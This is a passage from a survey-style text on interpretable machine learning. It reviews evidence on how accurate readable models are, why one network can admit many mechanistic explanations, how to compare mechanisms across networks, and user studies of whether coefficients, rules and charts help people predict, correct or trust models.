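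So the argument has to be tested by comparing accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. On the 137 datasets where the target was a quantity, the ranking was clear. Explainable boosting machines, additive models with curves built from small trees, were the most accurate. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, was close behind, while single trees and plain linear models were much less accurate. On the 79 datasets with yes/no targets, the boosting machines were slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the other methods were hard to rank.

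The yes/no results fit Rudin's argument, since several very different kinds of readable model did about equally well. When predicting quantities, the simplest models were noticeably less accurate, though more flexible readable models avoided much of that loss. The study included no opaque models, so we cannot tell from it what a developer gives up by choosing a readable one.

Other comparisons do include them, with mixed results. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The CORELS rule lists matched the accuracy of random forests, but Krishnamoorthy's trees were less accurate than XGBoost on medical data, by a small but statistically significant amount. For tables of named features, readable models therefore seem to lose little accuracy,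 and sometimes none. That is a good reason to try a readable model first, but these comparisons provide little evidence about images or text.

Finding the readable model takes extra time. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than ordinary greedy trees and almost as accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train. For yes/no targets, the size and structure of a dataset barely helped predict which method would do best, so a developer has to try several.

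### Many explanations of one network

A single network can have as many explanations as a dataset has models that fit it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

They looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. The same neuron can match more than one gate. For example, suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as on, and an AND gate if only 2 does. Although the gates chosen for a circuit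 also had to fit together, each circuit still had 535.8 valid interpretations on average.

In the second, they began with an algorithm and looked for neurons whose values could represent its intermediate steps. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "only the first is on, or only the second". To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

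As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, excluding networks where the search found none. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

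So many explanations succeed partly because the test is weak, since Drori's misleading circuits also worked alone. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Their evidence comes from tiny networks, and nobody has shown whether larger ones have this problem to the same degree, but it is now hard to assume that a successful explanation is the only one.

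Each of the 159 matches correctly predicts what happens when someone swaps the values it describes, so all of them can be useful for controlling the network. But they cannot all support the claim that the network computes XOR by one particular method.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask an easier question, which is whether two networks use the same method, whatever it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate the answer by sampling:

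1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Compare the activations of each original with those of its own variant and those of the other network. Since the order of neurons is arbitrary, similarity depends on how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Count how often the variant is at least as similar as the other network. If both networks use the same method, this should happen about half the time.

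With two comparisons per round, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the count and n the number of rounds. If the variant is closer in 20 of 40 comparisons over 20 rounds, s/n is 1 and the score is 1. If it is closer in all 40, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

The first test used transformers whose algorithms were known. Each transformer had to decide whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using one of six algorithms written for the test. Four algorithms were based on sorting and two on counting, and there were 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy barely distinguished them. Congruity was high between transformers using the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting.

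A further experiment compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies that traced the circuits had also found different ones in each family. If such results are reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

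The method still has the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. Making the variants of the language models requires a circuit to decide which parts are irrelevant, and several circuits may fit. Sun and Toneva also found that some individual pairs from different families were more similar than expected, and could not explain why.

### Which statements carry over

A statement that depends only on a model's outputs holds for any model with the same outputs, but a statement about the model's parameters or structure may be true of only that trained model. For example, when the features of an additive model are strongly related, its curves may differ from those of another additive model that makes the same predictions.

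| Statement | True of every model with the same outputs? | True of every equally accurate model? |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt and long employment are a sufficient reason for acceptance | Yes | Not always |
| The late payment has a Shapley value of +5/24 for this decision, with all eight profiles as background | Yes | Not always |
| A late payment counts for twice as much as high debt | Not always | Not always |
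| The model considers debt before employment | Not always | Not always |
| A particular neuron computes OR | Not always | Not always |
| Shuffling race and sex raises the loss by at most 56 per cent | Yes | Yes, within the class and margin studied |

An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused a loan needs information about the model that made the decision, even if an equally accurate model would have relied on something else. A researcher who wants to learn about borrowers should check whether a finding holds across all the equally accurate models, because one model's reliance on late payments rather than debt collectors' calls may be arbitrary.

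Even agreement between models does not show what causes an outcome. The rule-based and additive models of pneumonia deaths learned the same misleading pattern about asthma.

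## What people can do with features, parameters and rules

A description can be faithful to a model without helping the people who read it. Researchers test whether it helps by giving people a task and measuring how well they do it. The four common tasks are predicting the model's output for a new case, saying whether the output would change if the case were different, noticing when the model is wrong, and making better decisions with the model's help. Doing well at one task does not guarantee doing well at another. For example, someone who can work out that the lender's formula refuses an applicant may not know whether that applicant would have repaid the loan.

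### Measuring understanding

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some participants had a model that used all eight, and others had one that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Within each group, some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

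In the first two experiments, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. For example, a participant might guess that the model will predict $1 million, see that it predicts $1.2 million, and then estimate $1.1 million for an apartment that actually sold for $900,000.

| Measure | What it compares | In this example |
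|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | The model's prediction and the person's guess of it | $200,000 |
| Deviation | The model's prediction and the person's own estimate | $100,000 |
| Prediction error | The actual price and the person's own estimate | $200,000 |

A small simulation error shows that the person understands what the model does. A small deviation is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong. It also does not show whether the model changed anyone's mind, so in the third experiment participants estimated every price before they knew about the model. The researchers then calculated

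weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If the person in the example had first estimated $800,000, the weight of advice would be 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, meaning the person would have moved three quarters of the way towards the prediction.

### Predicting the output

People who saw two coefficients predicted the model's output best. They only had to remember that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In a pilot study, the first estimates these participants made, before they saw the model's predictions, were also closer to those predictions, probably because they had started to use the coefficients themselves.

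People who saw eight coefficients were the worst at simulating the model, worse even than people who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments that measured simulation. It supports Lipton's view that being linear is not enough to make a model simulatable.

The kind of calculation matters as well as the number of terms. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers to multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for the output, and others asked how the formula behaved as one variable changed, for instance whether it could become negative. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a linear model to the result:

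score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. An extra addition therefore lowers the predicted score only slightly, while a sine lowers it by several points and a sine of a square root lowers it more. The model explains only about half of the variation in the scores and is based on 73 groups of answers, so its coefficients are rough. It also combines the two kinds of question, so it cannot separate the effect of nesting on calculating an output from its effect on describing a trend.

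### Tables, trees, lists and sets

The same rules can be easier or harder to use depending on their layout. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared decision trees, ordinary rules with simple conditions, and two further formats:

- **Decision tables** list combinations of conditions with the decision for each, like the table of the lender's eight kinds of applicant.
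- **Oblique rules** have conditions that test a weighted sum of features, such as "2 × late payment + high debt − long employment is at least 2: refuse".

Participants answered more accurately, more quickly and more confidently with decision tables than with any other format, and most said tables were the easiest to use. A reader of a table only has to find the right row. But a full table for 20 yes/no features would have more than a million rows, so this advantage probably depends on the problem being small, or on merging rows that lead to the same decision. Preferences may also vary with the task, since an earlier study of games found that people preferred trees to tables.

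Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) compared unordered rule sets with ordered rule lists. People using rule sets were faster and more accurate at describing where a model's decisions change, according to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). This is probably because the reader of a list has to keep all the earlier rules in mind. A set whose rules contradict each other could lose this advantage.

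### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues also tested which properties of a rule set make it hard to use. They invented rules about which food or medicine suited various aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. For each question, participants had a rule set and three facts about an alien, and had to choose a suitable recommendation, check one the researchers supplied, or say whether changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was suitable.

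The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments, three about food and three about medicine. They analysed the answers of the 367 who got every practice question right and did not take unusually long breaks. The results therefore apply to people who can already follow such rules.

| Change to the rule set | Effect on the time for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second longer |
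| One more term in each rule's output | About 2 seconds longer |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds longer |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | 8 to 13 seconds shorter |
| Repeating a condition in more rules | No significant effect |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. For example, the lender could call applicants "stretched" if they have high debt or short employment, and then refuse any stretched applicant with a late payment. Programmers often name such combinations to make a program easier to read. In these experiments people were faster without the names, possibly because with them they had to look up each definition before applying the rule. Other researchers have found that meaningful intermediate concepts can help, so unfamiliar names may partly explain the result.

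The comparison between concepts and lines is also uneven. Participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply, so it is unsurprising that a concept added more time than a line. The effect of concepts was statistically significant in both settings, while the effect of extra lines and output terms was significant in only one.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules may have made them take longer. A doctor with two minutes per patient wouldn't have that extra time and might make more mistakes.

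### Saying what would change the output

Questions about a changed fact were the hardest. In five of the six experiments, readers took significantly longer to answer them than to choose a recommendation, with differences of 14 to 21 seconds. Some of this extra time is unavoidable, because readers have to apply the rules both before and after the change.

People also made more mistakes when answering questions about a change than when choosing a recommendation. In the two experiments on the size of the rule set, their odds of being correct were about a fifth as high. The scoring may exaggerate this difference, because the researchers accepted any combination of correct categories as a recommendation, while a question about a change had only one right answer.

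This is still a useful warning for explanations of refused loans. An applicant usually wants to know what would lead to acceptance, and may not easily work that out even if they can follow the rules that led to the refusal.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

Seeing a model's coefficients can make people worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an imaginary apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not adjust for this unusual combination and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. They also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without any model estimated that apartment's price best.

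In the third experiment, everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model, and the coefficients made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that visible coefficients distract people from the apartment itself, and that estimating first makes them look at it more closely. To test this, they told some participants in the fourth experiment that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again kept people closer to the inflated price if they hadn't been told this. Participants who had been told corrected the model more, and the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

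The researchers attribute the problem to information overload. This may be right, but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so very few numbers would have to cause the overload. The coefficients may instead have made the high price look justified, because participants could see how the model calculated it. The message could also have weakened that impression, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

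The coefficients did help the researchers themselves. They saw that the model valued each bathroom at $350,000 and designed apartments that it would misprice as a result. Coefficients may therefore be more useful for finding a model's weaknesses in advance than for checking individual predictions.

### Data scientists and their charts

The apartment experiments tested members of the public, and experts might do better. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists who used either the curves of an additive model or SHAP plots of an ensemble of trees. Both models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with almost equal accuracy. The researchers altered the data to create common problems, then watched eleven data scientists explore the model and answer questions about it.

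| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Replaced the age of a tenth of high earners with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Divided weekly working hours at 30, 60 and 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
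| Too little evidence | Asked how to improve the model from 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Most participants noticed the last two problems, which were practically stated in the questions. Far fewer noticed the four that they had to find in the data or charts, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The altered ages produced a sharp spike at age 38 in the model's predictions. One participant who saw it commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

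Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those with the additive model answered questions about their charts more accurately and with less effort than those with SHAP plots. But most participants in both groups could not explain the numbers. For charts of a single prediction, only 5.6 per cent accurately described what the score axis meant, and 54.6 per cent did not understand it at all. Many thought it showed the model's prediction or the correct answer.

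About half of the participants received charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the additive model, but they were about as willing to deploy it as those who had the correct charts. Across the survey, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. People who had more experience of machine learning or who read the charts more accurately gave lower ratings.

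These results show that many data scientists trust charts they don't understand, but not that the charts made them worse at their work. The study had no group without charts, and participants might have missed even more problems without them. The results also suggest that the pneumonia model's asthma pattern could easily have gone unnoticed, even in a graph.

### Making better decisions

A model can improve decisions even if its users don't understand it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people with a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better than people without one, whether or not they could see the model's coefficients. They would have done even better by always copying the model's prediction.

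People who saw a simple model with two coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its coefficients, and their weight of advice was no higher. In the first experiment, they said they were slightly more confident in the model, but this did not affect their estimates. People who saw all eight coefficients made the largest errors in the first two experiments.

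When a model is usually more accurate than its users, they can improve on it mainly by recognising the cases it gets wrong. Showing people the model's coefficients made this harder in three of the four experiments. Asking people for their own estimate first and pointing out unusual cases seemed to prevent the harm, and neither of these simple changes requires anyone to understand the model.

All this evidence comes from one linear model of apartment prices. The eight-feature version had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which may have looked like a mistake to participants who did not know that it adjusted for bedrooms and bathrooms. A doctor who uses a model every day may learn weaknesses that participants could not learn from twelve apartments.

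### Short rules and convincing rules

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) questions the common assumption among developers that people prefer shorter rules. It does this by separating three properties. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it as an explanation. For example, a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered days is easy to apply, but people who know about weather would not believe it.

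In one study, 390 people gave nearly 3,000 judgments about rules that algorithms had learned in four subject areas. There was no evidence that people thought shorter rules were more plausible, and in two of the areas they tended to prefer longer ones.

Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two facts together to be more probable than one of them alone. Adding a condition to a rule can never make it cover more cases, but can make it sound more like a complete story. The rule "refuse if payments were late, debt is high and employment is long" may seem to be based on more information than "refuse if payments were late and debt is high", although the third condition is unnecessary.

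Developers who choose explanations by asking people which ones they find convincing may therefore end up with rules that contain unnecessary conditions. The preference for longer rules is compatible with the finding that longer rule sets take more time to use, because people can accept an explanation that they are slow to apply.

### Comparisons between the sources

These experiments mostly compare versions of one source, such as visible and hidden coefficients or different layouts of rules. Huysmans and colleagues' test comes closest to comparing parameters with rules, because an oblique rule contains coefficients. Their result suggests that people would answer questions about the lender's decisions more accurately from the table of eight applicants than from the formula. It does not show whether the formula would be better for other questions, such as how close an applicant is to the threshold.

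A fairer comparison would give each group either the lender's formula, its rule list or its table, and ask every group to do all four tasks. Since the three descriptions produce the same decisions, any difference between the groups' results would come from the form of the description. The study should also include a group that sees only the predictions, because experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show that people can do worse with a description than without one.

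The experiments also provide little evidence about neural networks, since they used named features, simple formulas or invented rules. The tests of learned features and weights described earlier mostly used language models as readers. Those readers usually predicted when a feature would be active or which text did not belong, which is easier than predicting what the whole network will do. When Poché and colleagues asked language models to predict another model's outputs, explanations helped only a little.

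The bracket circuit is more encouraging, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict new mistakes. But they had found the circuit themselves, so their success shows that experts can use such a description to find errors. It doesn't show that a user given the finished description could do the same.
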